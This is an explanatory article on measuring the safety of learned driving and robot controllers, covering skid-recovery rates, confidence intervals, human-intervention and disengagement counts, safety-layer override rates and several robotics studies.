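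| Heading error | 5° | A car pointing out of the lane |
| Cross-track error | 1.1 m | A car outside the lane |

The car must meet all seven conditions at once. If its cross-track error exceeds 1.1 m before then, the trial is a failure. Each simulated trial ends after about 20 seconds or 46 m of travel, but successful recoveries took only about a second on average, so the time limit probably had little effect.

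This definition is more complete than the earlier ones, but it is lenient in some respects. The car only has to enter the region, not stay there. Ilie and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to stay, because the limits on the two rates of change exclude a car that is merely passing through. But those limits are so loose that they exclude only a car that would cross half the permitted range in a single time step of 0.01 seconds. A car whose sideslip was changing by 50° per second could count as recovered and be outside the 4° limit again 0.08 seconds later.

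The sideways limit is generous too. The lane is 2.2 m wide for a 1:10-scale car, which corresponds to 22 m at full size. The limit for a successful recovery is the same as the limit for a violation, so a car could count as recovered while driving parallel to the lane a meter from its center.

### Learning to recover by racing first

Racing drivers on slippery surfaces drift, or deliberately slide, through corners. Ilie and colleagues reasoned that a policy that had learned to drift would already be able to handle a skid. They trained such a policy in two stages in Gym-Khana, a simulator they built for driving at the limit of tire grip.

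In the racing stage, the policy received a reward for progress along a track and a penalty for leaving it. It trained for 120 million time steps, or about two weeks of driving, on the track and its mirror image. The reward had no term for drifting, but the policy learned to drift because that is the fastest way through a slippery corner.

In the recovery stage, the policy trained for another 50 million steps on a straight lane. Each trial began with random sideslip of up to 20°, a yaw rate of up to 45° per second and a heading error of up to 45°. The policy received 100 points for reaching the recovered region and lost 50 for leaving the lane and 0.01 for each time step, so faster recoveries scored higher.

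The researchers kept the network that chooses the steering and speed commands. They reset the network that estimates future reward because its estimates applied only to racing. They also added more random variation to the commands so that the policy would try new maneuvers instead of repeating the ones it learned for racing.

### The 294 starting states

Ilie and colleagues tested the policy from 294 starting states, covering every combination of seven sideslip angles, seven yaw rates, two speeds and three heading errors. Sideslip ranges up to 80° in either direction, so the car may be moving almost sideways. The yaw rate ranges up to 745° per second, or about two full turns a second. The speeds are 4 and 5 m/s, and the heading errors are about −10°, zero and 10°.

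Nearly all of these states are more extreme than any in the recovery training. Of the 49 combinations of sideslip and yaw rate, only the one with both at zero lies within the training ranges. Two starts with that combination also have no heading error, so they appear to meet all seven conditions before the controller acts.

The researchers compared the policy with two conventional controllers. The Stanley path tracker, a well-known steering program, steers based on the heading and cross-track errors. It can't brake or accelerate, so it kept the car's starting speed. The model predictive controller repeatedly predicts the car's motion and plans the best commands for the next moments. It used a simplified tire model to run fast enough, but that model is less accurate in a skid.

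They also tested versions of the policy that had skipped parts of the training. The table's last column covers only the 38 starts from which the Stanley tracker recovered, and the numbers in brackets show how many of those each controller recovered from.

| Controller | Recoveries out of 294 | Recovery rate | Change from Stanley | Mean recovery time | Mean time on Stanley's 38 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
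| Stanley path tracker | 38 | 12.9% | – | 0.789 s | 0.789 s (38) |
| Model predictive controller | 43 | 14.6% | +13.2% | 0.813 s | 0.774 s (34) |
| Racing, then recovery | 109 | 37.1% | +186.8% | 0.740 s | 0.347 s (37) |
| Racing only | 95 | 32.3% | +150.0% | 1.227 s | 0.969 s (36) |
| Recovery only | 94 | 32.0% | +147.4% | 0.450 s | 0.352 s (36) |
| Recovery only, wider range of starts | 87 | 29.6% | +128.9% | 0.391 s | 0.335 s (36) |
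| Recovery only, gradually harder starts | 92 | 31.3% | +142.1% | 1.375 s | 0.873 s (36) |

Nearly all of the Stanley tracker's recoveries began in states where the car's rotation was already turning it out of the slide. The racing policy also recovered from states where the rotation was making the slide worse.

The policy trained only on racing made 95 recoveries, about as many as the 94 made by the policy trained only on recovery, even though it had never practiced the recovery task. The policy trained on both made 109. To test whether racing helped only by exposing the policy to a wider range of states, the researchers trained recovery-only policies on wider ranges, either all at once or in gradually harder stages. Neither approach did better than ordinary recovery training, so the benefit seems to come from what the policy learns from racing.

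### Why 37.1% and 186.8% are both true

Out of 294 starting states, the policy recovered from 109 (37.1%) and the Stanley tracker from 38 (12.9%). The policy's 71 additional recoveries raise the recovery rate by 24 percentage points, which is a 186.8% increase over the tracker. The policy still failed to recover from 185 states.

The absolute rate depends on where the researchers set the edges of the grid. They widened the ranges of sideslip and yaw rate until no controller could recover from the most extreme corners, so the grid includes states from which recovery may be impossible. If they had added one more step of sideslip and yaw rate on every side, and no controller had recovered from the new states, the grid would have 486 starts and the policy's rate would fall to 22.4% without any change in its behavior. If they had instead kept only the 110 starts from which the policy or the Stanley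 tracker recovered, the policy's rate would be 99.1%.

The relative improvement would be 186.8% in both cases, because hopeless starts add nothing to either controller's count. This is a good reason to report it, and Ilie and colleagues call the absolute figures "not intrinsically meaningful". But the relative figure also depends on the grid. If the grid had 100 extra starts from which both controllers always recovered, the counts would be 209 and 138, an improvement of only 51%.

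The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. The policy's 109 recoveries are 153% more than the model predictive controller's and 16% more than the recovery-only policy's. The Stanley tracker is a weak baseline in a skid because it cannot control its speed. Ilie and colleagues do not claim to have beaten the best predictive controllers designed for drifting.

### Comparing recovery times

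A mean recovery time includes only successful trials. A controller that recovers from more of the difficult states can therefore look slower, because those recoveries take longer.

The policy trained on racing and recovery had a mean recovery time of 0.740 seconds, compared with 0.450 for the recovery-only policy. On Stanley's 38 starts, where the two policies succeeded almost equally often, their times were nearly identical, at 0.347 and 0.352 seconds. Most of the difference came from the other 256 starts, where the racing-trained policy recovered from 72 in 0.942 seconds on average and the recovery-only policy from 58 in 0.511 seconds. The extra recoveries probably explain part of that difference, and Ilie and colleagues also think the racing-trained policy spends time on drifting maneuvers that a straight lane doesn't require.

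A fair comparison of recovery times uses only states from which both controllers recover. On the 38 starts from which the Stanley tracker recovered, the racing-trained policy took less than half as long, even though the two controllers' overall mean times were similar, at 0.740 and 0.789 seconds.

The mean recovery time can also be misleading when a few trials take very long. The policy trained on gradually harder starts had a mean of 1.375 seconds but a median of 0.455 seconds, so at least half of its recoveries were much faster than the mean.

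Another solution is to report the share of all trials that end in recovery within a given time. Berntzen and colleagues give a median recovery time of 3.26 seconds for their line-following robot, again counting successes only. Of all 119 episodes, including the 16 failures, only about 43% ended in recovery within that time, and about 78% within 7.3 seconds. These figures combine speed and reliability, and a controller cannot improve them by failing on the hard cases.

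### The hardware runs

Ilie and colleagues then tested the policy on F1TENTH, a 1:10-scale research car. They put 3D-printed plastic covers on its tires and drove it on a smooth epoxy floor so it would skid at low speeds. Before the test, they adjusted the simulator to match the physical car and retrained the policy from the beginning. Cameras around the room tracked the car's position and motion.

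To create a skid, they replayed a recorded series of commands and then gave the controller full control. They chose three starts they expected to produce both successes and failures. They ran each controller 30 times from each start. One file was corrupted, which left 179 valid runs.

| Start | Typical sideslip | Typical yaw rate | Typical heading error | Racing-trained policy | Stanley tracker |
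|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −6° | 45° per second | −16° | 30 of 30 (100%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Medium | −19° | 92° per second | 0° | 28 of 29 (96.6%) | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |
| Hard | 28° | −120° per second | −36° | 15 of 30 (50%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |

In total, the policy recovered in 73 of 89 runs on the physical car, or 82%, compared with 37.1% in simulation. Even the hard start on the physical car was mild compared with the simulated grid, where sideslip reached 80° and the yaw rate 745° per second, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the policy worked better on the physical car.

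The starts also varied from run to run, because the same commands never produced exactly the same skid. In the middle half of the runs from the hard start, the yaw rate ranged from 70° to 176° per second. This variation complicates the comparison of recovery times. From the medium start, the Stanley tracker's mean time was 0.610 seconds and the policy's was 0.709, but the tracker's mean covers only four recoveries, probably from the four mildest skids, while the policy's covers 28. The result from the easy start is more convincing, because the policy was faster, at 0.665 seconds against 0.815, even though the same bias favors the tracker, which failed nine times.

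The car stopped as soon as it met the seven conditions, and each simulated trial also ended at that point. Neither experiment tested whether a nominal controller could take over and keep driving safely.

### How certain is a rate from 30 runs?

The policy recovered in 15 of 30 runs from the hard start, but another 30 runs might produce 12 recoveries or 18. Its true recovery rate is the share of runs in which it would recover over endlessly many runs of the same test. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance of success, the number of recoveries follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 30 tosses of a biased coin.

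A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. If researchers calculated a 95% interval after every experiment, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The simplest formula is

p ± z · √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 15 of 30, this gives 50% plus or minus 18 percentage points.

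The formula fails for 30 of 30. Since 1 − p is then zero, the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, as if 30 runs could prove that the car never fails. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval instead, which remains reliable for small samples and extreme rates:

center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

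For 15 recoveries in 30 runs, the center is 0.5 and the half-width is 0.168, so the interval runs from about 33% to 67%. For 30 recoveries in 30 runs, the center is 0.943 and the half-width is 0.057, so the lower limit is about 89%. A perfect score in 30 runs is therefore compatible with a car that fails one time in ten, which would recover in all 30 runs in about 4% of experiments.

At the other extreme, the Stanley tracker's result of 0 of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. Its result from the medium start, 4 of 30, gives an interval of 5.3% to 29.7%. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports the same interval for a robot arm that assembled a gear in 4 of 30 attempts.

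These intervals are wide, but they are enough to show that the policy beat the tracker:

| Start | Racing-trained policy, 95% interval | Stanley tracker, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89–100% | 52–83% |
| Medium | 83–99% | 5–30% |
| Hard | 33–67% | 0–11% |

The two intervals do not overlap for any of the three starts. Detecting smaller differences takes far more runs. According to Gao and colleagues, reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. The lane-return test by Pahk and colleagues used only ten starts per method. Its results of 4 of 10 and 7 of 10 have intervals of 17–69% and 40–89%, which overlap widely. These intervals are only a rough guide, because the researchers chose the starts deliberately rather than at random. The same caution applies to the 109 of 294 simulated recoveries, which are a complete count over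 a fixed grid.

Hardware runs may also not be fully independent. Gao and colleagues warn that trials can share a setup or an operator, or follow one another without a break. Ilie and colleagues note that their car's behavior changes with battery charge and tire wear. If a worn tire caused several failures in a row, 30 runs would contain less information than 30 independent ones, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives.

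A confidence interval also doesn't account for a change in conditions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that folds T-shirts with two robot arms. From four starting positions, it succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, which gives an interval of 43–82%. After someone reorganized the laboratory, it failed in all eight runs from the same positions. The researchers could detect the change only because they had recorded the starting positions and could reproduce them closely. For comparing controllers, they recommend alternating between them within one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running.

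## What does a count of human interventions show?

A recovery rate describes what a robot does on its own. On a long test drive, a person usually stands by to take over when something goes wrong, and researchers often count these takeovers to measure how well the robot drives. The count is easy to collect and relates directly to cost, since a robot that needs help every few minutes needs a full-time attendant. But a person decides when to intervene, so the count also depends on who was watching, what instructions they had and where the robot was driving.

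### Several ways to measure one drive

Suppose a small test car drives ten trials of 2 km each, or 20 km in two hours. In this invented log, the operator intervenes five times:

| Trial | What happens | Time under human control | Distance under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The car drifts toward the line and the operator steers it back | 10 s | 30 m |
| 5 | The car stops at a shadow and the operator drives it past | 40 s | 100 m |
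| 5 | The car drifts again and the operator steers it back | 10 s | 30 m |
| 8 | The car leaves the lane and the operator drives it to the next straight section | 240 s | 640 m |
| 9 | The operator stops the car because a pedestrian is close to the road | 60 s | 0 m |

The operator is in control for six minutes and 0.8 km in total, and the car drives the other 19.2 km itself. Researchers could report this drive in any of the following ways:

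| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per trial | 5 / 10 | 0.5 |
| Trials with at least one intervention | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Interventions per hour | 5 / 2 h | 2.5 |
| Interventions per kilometer | 5 / 20 km | 0.25 |
| Mean distance between interventions | 19.2 km / 5 | 3.84 km |
| Share of time under human control | 6 min / 120 min | 5% |
| Share of distance under human control | 0.8 km / 20 km | 4% |

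A ten-second correction and a four-minute drive each count as one intervention, while the shares of time give more weight to long interventions. The intervention in trial 8 makes up a fifth of the count but two thirds of the time under human control.

The number of takeovers and the share of distance under human control can change by different amounts. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) trained a policy for sidewalk robots and then fine-tuned it on human preferences. Fine-tuning cut takeovers per distance driven by 52.1%, but the share of distance under human control fell by only 40.0%. The remaining takeovers therefore covered about 25% more distance on average, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly eliminated short ones.

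The mean distance between interventions combines both effects. *PIVOT* (2026), a study of off-road robots, defines it as the distance the robot drove itself divided by the number of interventions. In a stretch of woods, a new way of judging terrain reduced interventions from five to two and raised the mean distance tenfold, from 16.2 m to 164.8 m. The increase was so large because the robot also drove 92.6% of the stretch itself, up from 22.7%.

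Some systems share control with a person by design, so a takeover does not always mean that something went wrong. *AURA* (2026), which tests one such system on about 2.8 km of sidewalk routes, reports emergency interventions per 100 m separately from the overall share of human operation.

### What the count depends on besides the robot

Studies differ in when the operator intervenes. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), the operator steps in when the robot is about to hit dangerous terrain or commits to a route it would have to double back on to reach the goal. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, the operator responds to unsafe behavior, such as getting too close to a pedestrian. A robot that drives safely into a dead end would therefore add to the off-road count but probably not to the sidewalk count.

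Some events are hard to classify even with a clear rule. During a test of *WayTrace* (2026), a navigation system for city streets, the operator paused the robot at a crossing to check for trams, which the system could not yet react to. In the invented log, the stop for a pedestrian is a similar precaution. The long drive in trial 8 is a reset, because the operator moved the car to a new place instead of correcting its course. If the researchers left out both events, the count would fall from five to three, the mean distance between interventions would rise from 3.84 km to 6.4 km, and the time under human control would fall from six minutes to one.

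The number of interventions also depends on the route. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports six runs of more than an hour each, two of which needed an intervention. One occurred near a road crossing where the team had switched off obstacle avoidance to keep the robot from swerving into the road. In the other, the operator pressed the emergency stop because the robot could have passed a parked truck only by entering the oncoming lane. The same robot might have needed no interventions on a route without that crossing and that truck.

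Speed affects interventions per hour more than interventions per kilometer. If a car makes the same mistakes in the same places at twice the speed, its interventions per hour double but its interventions per kilometer stay the same. In practice, a faster car probably makes more mistakes, and the operator has less time to see whether it will recover before intervening.

Researchers also have to decide what happens after a failure. Some end the trial, which limits the count to one per trial. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026), the operator took over whenever the robot left a 400 m route or collided, and the trial continued. Two versions of an earlier method needed 19 and 11 interventions, and the new method needed 4. Continuing the trial provides more data, but each takeover also returns the robot to a good position.

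Recording the cause of each intervention makes a total much easier to interpret. Over the complete route in *PIVOT*, interventions fell from 11 with the older method to 3 with the new one. Eight of the original 11 occurred because the robot refused terrain it could have crossed, while all three that occurred with the new method were at impassable or dangerous places. The improvement came entirely from eliminating needless refusals, and the number of necessary interventions stayed at three.

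### What an early takeover hides

Suppose a car with a safety layer drifts more than 40 cm from the lane center 20 times, and in 17 of those cases the layer would bring it back before it touched the line. An operator who waits until the car reaches the line intervenes three times. A more cautious operator who takes over at 40 cm intervenes 20 times, and nobody learns that the layer could have handled most of these cases. Waiting is risky, though, because even an attentive operator needs a moment to react.

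Takeovers also make the recovery rate uncertain. Suppose that, in another test with 20 drifts, the car recovers 12 times and crosses the line twice, and the operator takes over the other six times. The recovery rate without the operator would have been 60% if every takeover was necessary and 90% if none was. Excluding the takeovers gives 12 of 14, or 86%, which is probably too high because operators tend to take over in the harder cases. Replaying the takeovers in simulation can narrow the range if the simulation matches the car closely enough.

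*From Imitation to Alignment* treats collision and success rates as less informative when an operator protects the robot, because the operator prevents most of the collisions that the researchers would otherwise count.

A run without interventions can still include a collision. On a more crowded day, the Go2-W robot bumped into another robot, kept going and finished the course without an intervention.

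### The override rate

The safety layer's own log provides a measure that doesn't depend on an operator. Tabbara and colleagues, whose layer follows written safety instructions, calculate the share of time steps in which the layer overrides the nominal command, then average it over all episodes. They call this override rate the "intervention rate" (IR). *From Imitation to Alignment* uses the same abbreviation for the share of distance under human control.

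Averaging the override rate over episodes gives short episodes as much weight as long ones. If the layer overrides 50 of 100 commands in one episode and none of 900 in another, the average is 25%, although the layer overrode 5% of all commands.

Tabbara and colleagues tested their layer on simulated robot arms. In one task, the arm had to place a block in a goal area, and in another it had to wipe up dirt. In both, it had to avoid objects named in an instruction such as "avoid the milk box", which the nominal controller ignored. The researchers compared a general layer, which reads the instruction, with specialized layers that each learned to avoid one object. All versions ran in the same 50 scenes. These results are for layers that received exact object positions from the simulator:

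| Task | Safety layer | Override rate | Collision rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block | None | – | 76% | 100% |
| Placing a block | Specialized | 17.7% | 48% | 62% |
| Placing a block | General | 8.8% | 46% | 60% |
| Wiping | None | – | 84% | 62% |
| Wiping | Specialized | 20.4% | 18% | 14.9% |
| Wiping | General | 19.4% | 48% | 8.6% |

The override rate measures how often a layer acts, but not how much safety its actions provide. In the wiping task, the two kinds of layer had nearly the same override rate but very different collision rates. In the placing task, the general layer was about as safe as the specialized ones with half as many overrides. When the general layer worked from camera images in that task, its override rate doubled to 18.4% while its collision rate stayed at 46%.

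The design of a test can also raise the override rate. In a third task, the arm had to stack colored blocks in a given order. The nominal controller always reached for the nearest block, and the researchers placed a wrong block nearest at the start. The arm could therefore succeed only if the layer overrode the controller. With four blocks and camera images, the general layer overrode 69% of steps, and the arm never completed the stack.

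The researchers also checked whether the general layer followed the instruction or avoided everything. They steered the arm toward a named object in some runs and toward an unnamed one in others. In the placing task, the arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and the unnamed one in 74%. With objects not in the training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the layer barely distinguished named objects from unnamed ones.

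Another open problem is how to define a violation without exact positions. The researchers showed images to eleven vision-language models, which can answer questions about them, and asked whether a violation had occurred. The model with the highest overall accuracy recognized only 56% of the violations. The team therefore trained its safety layer on distances that the simulator measured.

### Reading the two rates together

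An override rate and a manual intervention rate from the same drive say more together than either does alone:

- *Few overrides and few manual interventions.* The controller may be good or the route easy. However, a layer that misses dangers and an inattentive operator would produce the same numbers, so researchers also need to count collisions and near misses.
- *Many overrides and few manual interventions.* The layer corrects the controller often, and well enough that people rarely have to help. The maze-flying drone described earlier, whose layer changed about two fifths of its commands, may be such a case. The layer could also be too cautious, which would show up as slow or unfinished tasks.
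- *Few overrides and many manual interventions.* The layer may be missing dangers that the operator sees, or the operator may be taking over before the layer needs to act. The danger may also be of a kind that the layer does not monitor. A lane-keeping layer, for example, would not react to a tram.
- *Many overrides and many manual interventions.* The layer detects trouble, but its fallback cannot resolve it or leaves the robot stuck. The route may also be too difficult for both the controller and the layer.

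As with Recovery RL's violations, it helps to know whether the layer was already overriding the controller when the operator stepped in. If it was, the fallback probably needs improvement. If not, either the monitor missed the danger or the operator acted early. The log therefore has to record what the layer was doing at each takeover.

### Takeovers on a full-size car

In *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021) counted takeovers on a full-size Lexus. They trained a steering policy in a simulator built from recordings of real roads. On a test track, the policy had to steer around a stationary car or overtake a moving one at about 15 km/h, with a human driver ready to take over. The study tested the policy itself, not a safety layer.

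The driver took over in 3 of 63 trials, or 4.8%. The trials lasted about two hours in total, so the rate was 1.5 takeovers per hour. The table divides the same 63 trials in two ways and adds Wilson intervals:

| Condition | Takeovers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Other car stationary | 0 of 33 | 0–10% |
| Other car moving | 3 of 30 | 3–26% |
| Passing on the left | 0 of 32 | 0–11% |
| Passing on the right | 3 of 31 | 3–25% |

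All three takeovers occurred while the Lexus was passing a moving car on the right. This is only weak evidence of a pattern, because if the takeovers had fallen on trials at random, all three would have involved a moving car about one time in ten.

The distance between the two cars is more informative because every trial provides a measurement. The gap at the closest point averaged 1.41 m on the left and 0.74 m on the right. Wang and colleagues suspect the camera shifted slightly after calibration. A one-degree rotation would change the apparent position of an object 5 m ahead by about 9 cm.

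They also report an "intervention" rate of 16.7% for overtaking in simulated outdoor scenes. In simulation, an intervention meant that the two cars touched, whereas on the track it meant that the driver took over, which a careful driver does before any contact. Comparing 16.7% with 4.8% is therefore a poor way to judge whether the policy drove better in simulation or on the track.

### Learning from takeovers

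A takeover also shows the robot what it should have done. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, used this to train a delivery robot and a robot dog. Five times a second, the policy proposes a command, and a person either lets it pass or replaces it using a joystick. A network called Q learns to score commands. Whenever the person takes over in a state s, training pushes two scores toward fixed targets:

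Q(s, person's command) → +1

Q(s, policy's command) → −1

Most steps involve no takeover and have no such target. A further rule, applied to all steps, links each score to the best score available one step later:

Q(s, a) ≈ γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The symbols s′, a′ and γ mean the same as in Recovery RL's formula. The rule spreads the scores from each takeover to the steps before it. The policy learns to choose commands with high scores and, where the person took over, to imitate the person's command.

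Training took less than 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of supervised driving. The researchers then tested the delivery robot in a corridor, with 20 trials per task. It avoided stationary obstacles in 85% of trials and a walking person in 90%. A policy that only imitated a similar amount of human driving avoided stationary obstacles in 50% of trials and a walking person in 45%.

The method assumes that the operator's commands are right and that any command the operator lets pass is acceptable. An overcautious operator would therefore teach the robot to avoid harmless commands. The number of takeovers during training is also a poor measure of progress, because it falls both when the robot improves and when the operator starts to trust it. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem on the physical robots by measuring success after training.

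In simulation, a trained driving program replaced the person. It took over whenever it assigned the proposed command a probability below a fixed threshold. The new method needed fewer takeovers than three earlier ones. Using a fixed rule makes such comparisons fair, but it does not ensure that every takeover was necessary, since the program itself reached its destination only about 80% of the time.

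### Disengagement reports in California

The best-known intervention counts come from California's public roads. Under rules from 2014, companies testing self-driving cars had to report each year how often the system switched off because of a failure or a test driver took control for safety. As *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out, the definition required drivers to take "immediate" control when "safe operation" demanded it, but defined neither term.

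California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replaced these reports in April 2026. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to submit monthly reports of each case in which a test driver took over because of a system failure, with the time and coordinates, even if a simulation predicts that nothing would have happened. Companies must also report miles driven, hard braking and driverless cars that get stuck in traffic. These requirements start 120 days after the rules take effect.

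A purely precautionary takeover no longer seems to count. It would have counted under a draft explained in California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), even if the company later found the takeover unnecessary.

Critics object to using disengagement counts to rank companies. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the counts reflect where and how a company tests as well as how good its system is. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that drivers' ability to supervise varies, and that companies may try to improve the count instead of safety. The California DMV also says, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), that the old reports were not designed for comparing companies.

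Defenders of disengagement reports mostly value them for uses that don't require a ranking. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes earlier research that treated disengagements as possible signs of future accidents. In 2025, the DMV wanted to keep collecting the reports to learn which situations cause problems for a company's cars.

The main disagreement is about whether better data would make comparisons fair. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) proposed metrics that include time and place, which the old reports often lacked. The new failure reports contain both, but the mileage reports do not separate miles by type of road, so readers cannot tell whether one company tested on easier streets.

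### Zero interventions in ten hours

As robots improve, more tests end without a single intervention. That does not mean the true rate is zero. If interventions occur independently and at a constant average rate of λ per hour, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

At a rate of 0.3 interventions per hour, a ten-hour drive would have three on average, but about 5% of such drives would have none. At any higher rate, a drive without interventions would be less likely. Ten hours without an intervention are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 0.3 per hour, or one every 3 hours and 20 minutes. For T hours without an intervention, the upper limit on the hourly rate is about 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three.

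| Interventions in ten hours | Observed rate per hour | 95% upper limit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.05 |

These are one-sided limits, which bound the rate only from above. A two-sided 95% interval for zero interventions in ten hours would extend to 0.37 per hour.

It takes about 300 hours without an intervention to show that a robot needs help less than once in 100 hours. If one intervention occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 hours. Severe accidents are much rarer, and Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating a difference in safety would take hundreds of millions of miles.

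Comparing two controllers is also difficult when interventions are rare. Suppose each runs for ten hours, and controller A needs no interventions while controller B needs two. If the controllers were equally good, both interventions would happen under B a quarter of the time. If B needed five and A none, that chance would be 1 in 32, about 3%, so the result would be reasonable evidence that A is better.

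All these figures assume that interventions are independent, which is often untrue on a test track. A car that circles one loop for ten hours may pass the same difficult bend 200 times. If it handles that bend well, it can finish without an intervention and still fail at the first unfamiliar bend on another road.

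## Do safety layers reduce crashes and human interventions?

In the Duckietown lane-following project described earlier, people had to step in less often with a safety layer, but the public summary gives no counts. The cars learned through deep Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method. According to Duckietown, cars with the layer also learned faster, because they wasted fewer attempts on dangerous commands. It is unclear from the summary whether the layer itself was learned and whether it stayed on after training.

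Steinmüller, the student who ran the project, identified many ways to improve safety and the recovery rate. Some major problems came from neither the learning method nor the safety layer. Possible remedies include better software for estimating the car's position in the lane and additional sensors or cameras. The layer also ignored other vehicles, so a future version would have to learn to avoid them.

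Other studies report numbers, but nearly all of them count collisions, not manual interventions.

### A car that learned to drive in ten minutes

Evans, Betz and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, trained a 1:10-scale F1TENTH car from scratch on a physical track. A hand-built safety layer, which they call a supervisor, checked every steering command. The car drove at a constant 2 m/s and could not brake, so the supervisor had to keep it out of any state where steering alone could not prevent a crash.

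The researchers worked out the safe states in advance. Together these states form a viability kernel, the set of states from which the car can stay on the track forever. A state here consists of a position and a heading. The researchers divided the map into squares 2.5 cm wide and considered 41 headings in each square and nine steering angles. The calculation works by elimination:

1. Count every state on the track as safe.
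2. Remove each state from which all nine steering angles lead off the track or to a state already removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.

In symbols:

K₀ = all states on the track

Kᵢ₊₁ = { x in Kᵢ : F(x) ∩ Kᵢ ≠ ∅ }

F(x) is the set of states the car can reach from x in one time step. A state x stays in the kernel only if at least one state in F(x) is still in the kernel.

For example, a car of this size turns in a circle with a radius of about 0.78 m at full steering. If it points straight at a long wall, it needs at least that much room to turn parallel to it. The calculation therefore removes all head-on states closer than 0.78 m. (This ignores the car's width and any tire slip.)

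While the car drives, the supervisor predicts its next state and looks it up in the kernel. If the state isn't there, a conventional steering program turns the car toward the center line instead.

An override complicates learning because the car executes a command that the policy did not output. Evans and colleagues solved this by ending the training episode at each override and giving the policy a penalty of −1. A new episode starts from wherever the car is next. The policy receives no other reward, so it learns only to avoid overrides. A lap can contain many episodes, which gives the policy frequent feedback.

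Training on the physical car took two laps, or about 800 steps, and the car never crashed. At ten steps per second, that is only about 80 seconds of driving, but the whole process took about ten minutes because the car stopped after every 20 steps to update its neural network.

The researchers removed the supervisor for the final tests, so the tests measured what the policy had learned rather than what the supervisor could prevent. On a simulated, scaled-down copy of the Monaco racetrack, policies trained with the supervisor completed 95% of test laps. Conventionally trained policies, which had crashed and restarted during training, completed 70%.

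These averages cover only three trained policies per method, with 20 laps each. If two policies finished every lap and the third finished only 2, the average would also be 70%, so a single bad training run could explain much of the gap. But the supervised policies did better on the other three tracks too.

On the physical car, the researchers measured how smoothly the policies drove, not how often they crashed. The policy trained with the supervisor finished a lap in 32.5 seconds, compared with 35.5 seconds for a policy trained conventionally in simulation. It also steered more gently, averaging about 3° compared with 13°. However, the policies also differed in where they trained, so the supervisor may account for only part of the improvement.

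Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht (2023) tested the layer itself in a simulated follow-up at higher speeds, *Safe reinforcement learning for high-speed autonomous racing*. They used a worst-case nominal controller that picked speeds and steering angles at random. The layer overrode about three quarters of its commands, and the car did not crash in 50 test laps at up to 6 m/s. This protection depends on knowing the car's position accurately. When the researchers added random position errors with a standard deviation of 60 cm, most laps ended in a crash.

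### An hour of driving in an office

In *SAFER*, Srouji, Thomas and colleagues (2022) kept the safety layer on during the final tests. Their self-balancing office robot normally follows a human driver's commands. The layer has a hand-built part and a learned part. The hand-built part predicts the robot's path over a short time, based on how quickly it can react and brake. If the predicted path hits an obstacle, the robot makes an emergency stop. If an obstacle lies farther ahead, but within twice that time, a learned policy proposes a correction, and a quick search picks the best of 25 similar commands.

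The policy learned on physical robots. It received a large penalty whenever an emergency stop followed its correction, so it learned to act before a stop became necessary.

To compare different versions of the layer, an experienced operator drove set routes for one hour with each, in a part of the office that was new to the policy:

| Safety layer | Collisions | Emergency stops | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
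| None | 14 | – | 0.47 m/s |
| Emergency stops only | 4 | 27 | 0.31 m/s |
| Stops and a full search | 2 | 7 | 0.44 m/s |
| Stops and the learned policy | 3 | 8 | 0.53 m/s |
| Stops, learned policy and quick search | 1 | 3 | 0.51 m/s |

The drop from 14 collisions to 1 is very unlikely to be luck. If both hours had been equally dangerous, a split at least this favorable to the layer would occur about once in 2,000 tries. The evidence that the learned part prevents collisions is much weaker, because a split of 4 to 1 or better would occur by chance about one time in five. The learned part more clearly helped by cutting emergency stops from 27 to 3 and letting the robot drive faster.

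The same pattern appeared when a simple program, instead of the driver, steered the robot toward a half-closed doorway at full throttle. With emergency stops only, the robot hit something in 3 of 30 trials and never got through the door. With the complete layer, it got through 27 times without a collision. In another test, the operator spent ten minutes trying to crash the robot and caused five collisions with emergency stops only and none with the complete layer.

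### Physical robots in 2026

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) provides the best recent evidence. In its 180 trials, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting fixed obstacles or people walking nearby. The researchers tested three nominal policies outdoors, in a lobby and in a library. In each place, each policy drove the robot ten times with the safety layer and ten times without it.

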